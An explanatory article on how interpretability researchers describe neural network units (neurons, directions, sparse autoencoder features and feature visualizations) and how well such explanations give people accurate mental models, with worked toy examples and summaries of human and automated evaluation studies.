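# Giving people an accurate mental model of a neural network's internal units

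## Units, explanations and mental models

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose the arrangement of these steps and the training procedure, but training determines the numbers used in them, and nobody specifies what any intermediate result should stand for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies those intermediate results and tries to connect them with the network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what networks can do and what people know about how they do it.

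Measurements alone do not give a person an accurate mental model of a network's units, because the person still has to form true beliefs from them. The explanation must be true of the network and the reader must end up with true beliefs about it, and either can fail without the other.

### Inside a layer

Neural networks compute in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest case, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that input.

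The made-up network below is small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers as input and has one layer of three neurons.

| Neuron | Weights on the input | Activation on (2, 1) | Activation on (2, −1) | What it adds back, per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0.5) |
| B | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| C | (0.5, 2) | 3 | 0 | (1, 0) |

On the input (2, 1), neuron C's sum is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3. Neuron B's sum is −1, which becomes 0. The three values together, (2, 0, 3), are the layer's activation vector.

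A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Its value is the dot product of the weights and the activations, which means each activation is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. With weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) and activations (2, 0, 3), the value is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. On the input (2, −1), the same direction gives 1.2. Because the squares of the weights add up to 1, the value is also the length of the shadow that the activation vector casts on a line in that direction, so people call this calculation projecting onto a direction.

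The table's last column belongs to a design feature of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Attention layers move information from one position to another. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron), which hold the neurons, work on one position at a time. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives the update from one layer to the next as

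$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \mathrm{Attn}(x^l) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x^l + \mathrm{Attn}(x^l)\big)$$

The toy network has no attention, so only the MLP term matters. Its stream starts at (2, 1). Neuron A adds 2 × (0, 0.5) and neuron C adds 3 × (1, 0), so the stream becomes (5, 2).

Many MLP layers in current models are "gated", meaning each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, which produce two sums. The layer passes one sum through the non-linear function and multiplies the result by the other. A third set of weights determines what the neuron adds to the stream. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) takes the value after the non-linearity as the activation, so even a gated neuron has one activation value per position.

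The stream has no neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, along with all the weights connected to it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. The 700th entry of the stream is therefore no more special than any other direction in it, and researchers who study the stream mostly look at directions.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any scalar function of the network's inputs, meaning a function that returns a single number for each input. This covers a neuron, a direction, a channel in an image network (one pattern detector that the network slides across the picture), and a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary. It excludes an attention head, which outputs a whole vector.

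The definition is broad enough to include a direction with random weights, so calling something a unit does not imply that the network uses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes neurons, which are coordinates that come with the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables the model uses.

### Where the idea of a mental model comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thought works by running small-scale models of the world. He split prediction into three steps. A person translates outside events into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the new ones back into an expectation about events. This lets an engineer work out whether a bridge will bear a train before building it. Craik's favourite comparison was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor,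 a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output follows the height of the tide. A model only has to resemble its subject in the respects that matter at the time. Craik also thought that any working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

Two influential books titled *Mental Models* came out in 1983, as Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note. In one of them, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason with the models themselves, whereas Craik had assumed that reasoning proper uses verbal rules. Johnson-Laird's later summary, *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010), lists the theory's main assumptions. Each model represents what a set of possibilities have in common. Its structure matches, as far as possible, the structure of what it represents. When people build a model from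 a description, they include what is true according to the description and tend to leave out what is false. Leaving this out saves memory but leads to some predictable mistakes. Psychologists who explain reasoning through probability dispute the theory as an account of deduction, but the more modest idea that people predict with partial pictures could be true even if they are right.

The other book was a collection on how people understand particular things, such as electricity, heat and falling objects. It includes *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a chapter by Donald Norman, who had watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. Norman describes their mental models as incomplete, and says that people forget parts of them and confuse them with models of similar devices. People are also bad at "running" their models, that is, working through in their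 heads what the device would do next. Yet Norman holds that the purpose of a mental model is prediction, and that a model without predictive power has failed.

Nobody can hold a network's weights in mind, but a mental model of a unit can leave out nearly everything and still be accurate, as long as the predictions a person makes from it are correct. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) apply the concept to language models. They argue that people need good mental models of these systems beyond what any single task requires, so that human understanding does not fall behind the systems' abilities.

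### What an accurate mental model predicts

Suppose someone explains neuron C in the toy network with the words "C tracks the second number of the input". How good is that?

It is good at predicting when the neuron is active. A reader would correctly expect C to be active on (2, 1) and inactive on (2, −1). Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of most explanations as an understandable approximation of the function from an input to the unit's activation. For this goal, inputs that leave a unit inactive matter as much as inputs that activate it.

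A reader can't use the explanation to predict what changes if someone alters the neuron. If researchers set C's contribution to zero, which is called ablation, the stream ends at (2, 2) instead of (5, 2). Predicting this requires knowing that C adds to the first number of the stream, but the explanation only describes what C tracks.

Someone with an accurate mental model also knows roughly where an explanation stops applying. "C tracks the second number" is a fair rule while the first number is small but a bad one when it is large. On the input (8, 0), the second number is zero, yet C's activation is 0.5 × 8 = 4, higher than on (2, 1).

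Norman's calculator users had trouble with boundaries of this sort. One calculator needed two presses of CLEAR to empty all its registers. His users pressed CLEAR before every new problem on every machine, often several times, although the other types did not need clearing. Norman thought this was sensible, since an extra key press takes almost no effort and one rule for all calculators is easier to remember than three. The same habit is riskier with a neural network, where a person who trusts an explanation outside its range can get a wrong prediction and no warning.

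### The chain from network to reader

Norman distinguished the target system, the conceptual model that a teacher or designer invents to represent it accurately, and the mental model that the user forms. According to IxDF's *Mental models*, he added in 1988 that the designer cannot talk to the user directly and has to rely on what the product shows, which is open to interpretation, as a text is.

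Explaining a unit involves a similar chain, from the network to an explanation (a description, a set of examples or a chart) and from the explanation to a reader. The task is harder than Norman's because the person explaining a unit first has to find out how it works, whereas the designer of a calculator already knows.

The link from network to explanation fails when the explanation is false. Oikarinen and colleagues give an invented example in which a neuron in an image network is active only on pets, and the available pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Someone describes the neuron as responding to animals. A common way to check such a description is to show people the pictures that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. Those pictures are the two dogs and the cat, so "animal" gets the same perfect score as the correct answer, "pet".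 But a reader who understands the "animal" explanation and believes it will wrongly expect the neuron to be active on the flamingo.

A reader can misunderstand a true explanation. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants were told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or otherwise Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. They were also told that Jane is kneeling by the fire, and were asked whether she is looking at the TV. Most answered yes. This does not follow, because the part about Mark could be the true one, and in that case Jane may be kneeling by the fire without looking at the TV.

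Readers can make the same mistake with a description of a unit. Suppose this description is true: "whenever this unit is strongly active, the text is either French and about law, or a quotation and about medicine". If the unit is strongly active on a French passage, many readers would conclude that the passage is about law, though it might be a French quotation about medicine. The experiment shows that readers can draw false conclusions from true, plainly worded statements, but it tested sentences about people, so it doesn't measure how often this happens with unit descriptions.

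A reader can also predict a unit's activation perfectly and still be wrong about how the network works. Suppose the toy network's output is the first number of its final stream, which is 5 for the input (2, 1). Neuron A's activation equals the first input number whenever that number is positive. A reader who knows this can predict A without error, and may conclude that A carries the first input number to the output. But removing A changes the final stream from (5, 2) to (5, 1) and leaves the output at 5, because the stream carries the first input number to the output without A.

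Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons in real transformers remove information from the residual stream. The output weights of these neurons point almost opposite to their input weights, so they may delete the very thing that activates them. Someone who knew only what activates such a neuron could easily get its effect backwards. This is a practical problem because, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, most existing explanations of units concern inputs. They describe when a unit is active but not what effects it has.

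### Tools with a second model inside

Researchers used to look at neurons one at a time. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 that did this by hand and found some neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

Inspecting every unit by hand does not scale. According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream of a large model can hold up to tens of thousands of numbers, and each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. A network with that many layers and a stream of 10,000 numbers would have about 3.8 million neurons. At one minute per neuron, one person would need about 32 years of full-time work to inspect them all. There are also directions to inspect, and their number is unlimited.

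Even with unlimited time, a reader could not make sense of an activation of 3.6, or a vector of ten thousand such values, from the numbers alone. A person or an automated method has to connect the numbers with things people have words for.

Researchers therefore often use model-based tools, in which a second trained model stands between the network and the reader. One example is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from activation vectors. Sparse autoencoders are another example, as are language models that receive the inputs on which a unit is most active and describe what those inputs have in common. Each tool takes more data than a person could read and produces a result small enough to take in.

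The second model can be wrong, and its errors look to the reader like facts about the network. A language model shown only the pictures that most strongly activate the pets neuron might well label it "animal", and the reader couldn't tell from the label that it was wrong. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activation vectors only approximately, so its features omit whatever it fails to reconstruct. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of using this kind of research for AI safety, and a fluent explanation from a second model can easily create it. Finding such errors requires testing the explanation's predictions on the network itself, by trying new inputs or changing the unit.

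## Choosing which internal quantity to explain

Anyone explaining a layer must choose whether to explain a single neuron (or a channel, in an image network), a direction, an SAE feature, or the whole activation vector. This choice limits how good the explanation can be. If a neuron responds to four unrelated things, for example, any short description of it will either list all four or be false.

| Quantity | What a reader can learn from it | What it costs | What it hides |
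|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron or channel | When one computing element is active and what it adds | Nothing to find, since the architecture fixes the list | Patterns spread over several neurons |
| Direction | How strongly one chosen property shows up in the layer | Labelled examples, or another reason to pick this direction | Everything at right angles to it, and whether the network uses it |
| SAE feature | Which recurring patterns make up the layer's activity, including ones nobody thought to look for | Training a second network and describing thousands of features | Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild |
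| Whole activation vector | In principle, everything the layer holds at one position | Nothing to record, but people need another tool to read it | Where one piece of content ends and another begins |

The whole vector leaves nothing out, but it is hard for people to understand. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the space of possible vectors grows exponentially with the number of entries, and they see no way to understand it without splitting it into parts. Activation verbalizers, language models that turn a vector into text, are an attempt to make the vector understandable without splitting it.

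SAE features take more computation and labor than the other options. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each SAE, which covers a single layer of a fairly small language model. Someone then has to find out what the features respond to. *DECODE* (2026) gives the typical size of an SAE as 16,384 to 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand.

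### Why one neuron can respond to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Explaining only neurons is therefore problematic, although they are the obvious choice because they take no work to find.

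The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer can store more features than it has neurons because each feature has its own direction and the directions can overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone has found it.

Take a made-up layer with only two numbers, which has to store three features: Korean text, citations and web requests. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles. The best they can do is spread out evenly, 120 degrees apart:

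- Korean text: (1, 0)
- citations: (−0.5, 0.87)
- web requests: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, project the layer's vector onto that feature's direction.

| What the text contains | Stored vector | Korean reading | Citation reading | Web request reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A citation | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A citation in Korean text | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
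| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reading picks up minus one half of any other feature that is present, which is called interference. When only one feature is present, interference does no harm because a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes the unwanted −0.5. When two features are present, both readings drop to half their proper value. When all three are present, the vector is the same as if none were.

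The arrangement works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature appeared in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more would occur together in about 0.7% of inputs.

The table also shows that the first two entries of the vector have no single meaning when read individually, even though all three features are stored in an orderly way. The first entry is high for Korean text and negative for citations and web requests. The second is positive for citations and negative for web requests.

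Small networks arrive at such arrangements by themselves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of W is one feature's direction. With five features and a vector of two numbers, what the network stored depended on how often the features were zero. When they were almost never zero, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Three equally important, equally rare features in two dimensions give the triangle above.

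Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a layer has room for a huge number of features with little interference. It is less certain whether real networks use that room the way the toy networks do, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises.

Training can also produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron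 because its loss is lower.

They concluded that forcing neurons to be active less often would not make them readable. Forcing most of the weights to zero may work better. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a search through 4,096 neurons of such a "weight-sparse" transformer. The search found neurons marking each of 16 categories without using an SAE, and two of these neurons matched ones that researchers had found by hand. This approach helps only with networks trained that way.

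### Rotating the axes

Neurons are so often mixed that they may be no better than random directions, as some early work on image networks suggested. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this on AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise types of places.

"Network Dissection" counted how many different visual concepts matched at least one of the 256 channels in an image classifier's last convolutional layer, using a large set of images labeled for objects, textures and other concepts. It then multiplied the layer's output by a random rotation matrix, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old ones, and counted again. The count fell by 80%. With partial rotations, it fell more as the rotation grew larger.

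The network's accuracy can't change in this test because multiplying by Qᵀ undoes the rotation Q before the later layers run. If r is the rotated output and g is the later layers, then g(Qᵀr) is the original answer. Two layers can therefore produce the same behaviour even though one is far easier to describe. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the journal version, rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks tested.

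This is good evidence that individual channels in these networks are special. Elhage and colleagues suggest this is because a layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons. But the experiment compares neurons only with random mixtures, so a carefully chosen mixture could still be easier to name than any neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

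An SAE is a way of finding such mixtures without knowing in advance what they stand for. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from them. Bricken and colleagues use

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where W_e holds the encoder's weights, b_d and b_e are offsets, and d_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

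$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activation, which pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest activations, an approach known as TopK.

Suppose an SAE for the two-number layer has found the three directions above. Its offsets are zero, and its encoder weights are (1, 0.58) for Korean text, (0, 1.15) for citations and (−0.5, −0.87) for web requests. A citation in Korean text gives the vector (0.5, 0.87).

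The Korean sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 0.58 ≈ 1. The citation sum is 0.87 × 1.15 ≈ 1. The web request sum is about −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The feature activations are therefore (1, 1, 0), and the decoder adds (1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.87) to recover the original vector. Plain projection had given 0.5 for both features. The encoder can correct for the interference because its weights differ from the feature directions.

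Without the penalty, more than one set of activations would fit equally well. The three directions add up to zero, so activations of (2, 2, 1) rebuild the vector as well as (1, 1, 0) does. The penalty pushes training toward (1, 1, 0) because its activations sum to 2 rather than 5.

The same SAE does badly on a web request in Korean text. The encoder turns that vector, (0.5, −0.87), into (0, 0, 0.5). The Korean feature is inactive, and the web request feature has half its proper strength. A person looking at the list of active features could not tell that anything was wrong unless the display also showed the reconstruction error.

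Real SAEs work the same way on a larger scale. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B turn a vector of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 feature activations. Between 80 and 320 of these are non-zero, depending on the setting.

### Neurons against features

Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in a one-layer transformer. The transformer had 512 neurons and the SAE had 4,096 features. Adam Jermyn, one of the team, scored both without knowing which was which. His scores took into account how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the inputs and the unit's effect on the output.

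The team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and scored intervals separately, to avoid looking only at the strongest activations. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median score for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

That is a big gap, but it comes from a single rater, who was on the team, and from a very small network. Features also scored higher than neurons in a test that used a language model. Given a description of a unit, the model had to judge whether the unit makes a particular next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

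One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that matches this feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who inspected only neurons would not learn that the network responds separately to Arabic.

Larger models gave similar results. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that features score higher than neurons on automated measures of interpretability. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024, updated 2026) compares 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and finds the features more interpretable and more specific.

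Results from 2026 are more favorable to neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests neurons against transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. To make the comparison fairer to neurons than usual, it treats positive and negative activations of the same neuron as separate units and keeps only the strongest activations at each position.

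Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features on those strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable over the full range. This fits the earlier ratings, which covered the full range, and suggests that a neuron's description can be reliable as long as it is limited to strong activations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. In the later layers of the networks they examined, these copies typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. Transcoders did add detail, because for 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase itself in the text that activated that feature most. The same was true of the best neuron for almost none of the phrases. All the interpretability scores were automated, so we don't yet know whether people would find transcoder features and neurons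 equally readable.

Neurons also work well for finding which units produce a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "is" or "are" to match a subject. About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the effect, a set as small as the best sets of SAE features. The team concedes that a reasonably complete set of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

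### Are SAE features the network's own parts?

It is tempting to treat an SAE's dictionary as a parts list for the network. There are several reasons not to.

One problem with SAE features is that whoever trains the SAE decides how many there are, whereas the architecture fixes the neurons, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out. When Bricken and colleagues went from 512 features to 4,096 and then 16,384, one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) became three and then many more, which is called feature splitting. They reply that a small dictionary (set of features) summarises a larger one, like a map at a coarser scale. That's reasonable, but it means there is a single "base64 feature" only at some dictionary sizes.

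Splitting can also leave a feature inactive on examples that its description covers. The Arabic feature was inactive on several examples of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature was active instead. A reader who trusted the description "Arabic script" would predict those cases wrongly. Researchers use the term "feature absorption" when a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat concepts as sets of data points and work out when one SAE unit can match such a set and when it takes several.

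Dictionaries also change between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE turned up again in a second run. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders, the share was about 30% for dictionaries of 32,000 features and about 2% for dictionaries of a million.

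Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer the best defence on this point in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

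Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise, but each SAE divided that region differently. A reader can therefore put more trust in a feature that recurs across runs. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones, so a description that mentions them gives some warning that the feature may be unstable.

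The SAE also fails to rebuild part of the vector. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, they kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. A dictionary of 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. Bigger dictionaries shrink the error, but good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. All four types of SAE they tested captured 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. The recovered directions were the common ones, so the absence of a rare concept from a dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

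In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of an SAE at random values, or let feature directions turn at most about 37 degrees from a random start, and trained the rest on real language models. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting named concepts with a few features. Some of them could still learn a fair amount, because a 37-degree turn is enough for a direction to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target that started at right angles to it. Even so, the results show that a high interpretability score isn't enough to establish that a feature belongs to the network.

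SAEs have also disappointed in practical use. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAEs did no better than ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that SAEs lag well behind dictionaries built with labelled concepts for controlling or editing a model. Because these tasks name the concept in advance, the remaining case for SAEs is that they can help discover concepts nobody has named.

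Many users of SAEs never claimed that networks are really composed of features. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about this, though they take some encouragement from finding a nearly identical Arabic feature in a second network (correlation 0.91). Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", which seems about right on present evidence.

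### Choosing by the prediction

The best unit depends on what the reader needs to predict, so that is the place to start.

1. Write the prediction down. "Will this model treat the passage as legal text?" calls for a different unit from "What is this layer doing on passages where the model goes wrong?"
2. If the question names a property, fit a direction to labelled examples of it. An SAE adds cost here and, on the 2025 results, no accuracy.
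3. If the question is which parts of an MLP layer produce a known behaviour, begin with neurons, taking positive and negative activations separately. Limit the description to strong activations unless someone has checked the weak ones.
4. If nobody knows what to look for, or the neurons turn out to be mixed, use SAE features. Keep those that reappear in a dictionary trained from a different random start, see whether they split in a larger one, and show the reader how much of the vector the SAE failed to rebuild.
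5. If the question is what the layer holds at one position overall, use the whole vector with a tool that translates it, and treat the result as a list of guesses to test.
6. Before settling on a learned feature, find the neuron whose activations follow it most closely and make the same predictions with that. If the neuron does as well, explain the neuron, because it is certainly part of the network.

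## Showing people the inputs that activate a unit

The most direct way to explain a unit is to show people inputs that activate it and let them find the pattern. These inputs can be exemplars, which are real inputs from a dataset, or synthetic images made by feature visualization, in which a program generates an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Neither method needs a written description, though such descriptions often start from exemplars. Most of the experiments below use image networks, where a person can take in nine examples at a glance.

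### Choosing exemplars

To find exemplars, a researcher runs the network on a dataset, records the unit's activation on each input, and sorts the inputs by activation. Many displays show only the top of the list, which can mislead.

Suppose that, out of a dataset of 50,000 photographs, the ten that most strongly activate a unit in an image network all show long-haired dogs. These ten suggest that the unit responds to dogs, but random samples from each activation range give a different impression.

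| Activation | Photographs in this range | Five random samples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 60 | Five long-haired dogs |
| 6 to 8 | 240 | Two long-haired dogs, a Persian cat, a bear, a fox |
| 4 to 6 | 700 | A dog, a rabbit, a fur coat, a cat, a bison |
| Above 0, up to 4 | 2,000 | A dog, a squirrel, a fur hat, a wolf, a shaggy carpet |
| 0 | 47,000 | A car, a beach, a kettle, a church, a bicycle |

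The photographs in the middle ranges show fur. When each range is weighted by its number of photographs, about 23% of the photographs that activate the unit show a dog and about 87% show fur. These estimates are rough because they use only five samples per range, but even one photograph of a Persian cat that produces an activation of 7 casts doubt on "dogs" as a description of the unit.

The top ten images for a unit that responds only to fur can all show dogs, because the photographs with the most fur are mostly close-ups of long-haired dogs. If nine in ten of those photographs show dogs, the top ten will all show dogs about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

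The inactive photographs in the last row show that the unit is inactive on 94% of the dataset, but a car and a beach don't help the reader choose between "dogs" and "fur". Near misses are more useful for this because they fit a proposed explanation but leave the unit inactive, or nearly so. A near miss such as a hairless dog or a bronze statue of a dog would count against "dogs". A feather boa or a patch of dry grass would help settle whether the unit responds only to fur or to any fine, stringy texture. Near misses are rare in a random sample, so someone has to look for them with a particular explanation in mind.

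### Generating an image instead

Visual features rarely appear alone, which limits how well photographs can show what a unit responds to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, and a reader couldn't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the sky. A synthetic image could, in principle, contain only feathers.

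Feature visualization starts from random noise. A program calculates how the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, adjusts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this thousands of times. The objective is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, R(x) is the regularizer, a penalty on images with unwanted properties, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

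Without a regularizer, the optimized image tends to look like noise. A regularizer makes the image readable but also changes which image is optimal. For example, neuron C in the toy network has an activation of 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, and its two inputs can be treated as neighbouring pixels. With a penalty of ½(x₁² + x₂²), which only stops the pixels from growing without limit, the best image is (0.5, 2), an exact copy of the neuron's weights. Adding a smoothness penalty of ½(x₁ − x₂)² moves the best image to (1, 1.5) and lowers the activation from 4.25 to 3.5. The smoother image makes the first pixel look much more important to the neuron than it is.

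Researchers have used many kinds of regularizer on real networks. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image during optimization. Others shift and rotate the image between steps, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. MACO, a method from 2023, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its level in a typical photograph and adjusts only the phases, which determine where patterns appear in the image.

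Showing what a polysemantic unit responds to takes several images, so programs often generate a batch, with a term in the objective that rewards differences between the images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel set the weight of this term separately for each unit. They used the highest weight at which the images activated the unit at least as strongly as every photograph in the dataset. Generating one batch took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics processor, whereas a single pass over a dataset yields exemplars for every unit.

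*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects image patches that strongly activate the unit, then generates an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of the patches, rather than maximising the unit's activation. Suppose a channel in an earlier layer detects eyes and takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in a real patch. An image covered in eyes might give 5, 5, 5 and 5. With both lists sorted, the mean squared difference is (25 + 25 + 16 + 0)/4 = 16.5. The method reduces this difference, which discourages images that repeat one pattern everywhere, a common fault of older visualisations. It also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the chosen unit. This helps to keep out the grass behind an animal, which older methods might include just because the two occur together.

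In a study with 58 participants, VITAL's images received about ten times as many high ratings as those of competing methods, both for matching a class name and for matching image crops that strongly activate a unit. Ratings have no chance level to compare with, and the second task favours VITAL because the method builds its images to resemble such crops. A third task, in which participants said in their own words what an image showed, is more convincing. Their answers came closest to the correct class with VITAL.

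Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice study with 42 participants, who chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with an older method on nine units in the image classifier ResNet-50. Neither study compared these methods against natural exemplars, so it is still unclear whether VITAL's images work better than photographs.

### Can people pick the stronger image?

Older feature visualization methods did not explain a channel's activations better than photographs did. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using a forced-choice task on channels of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception V1. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine with very low activations, along with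 two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant picked the new photograph they thought had the higher activation, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Participants were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% when they were feature visualizations. Without references, they scored close to chance. Participants also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. The team had included photographs only as a baseline and was surprised that they helped more. People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't, and participants scored only slightly higher on units that looked especially interpretable than on randomly chosen ones.

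A second experiment varied the reference images participants saw. Participants answered correctly 73% of the time with one strongly activating photograph and about 65% with one synthetic image. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Adding more images and adding weakly activating ones both helped, so a display should include inputs that leave the unit inactive.

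These scores are close to the best people can do, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes. The task also doesn't require people to know which part of a photograph matters. Someone who thinks the fur unit responds to dogs will correctly choose a collie over a car.

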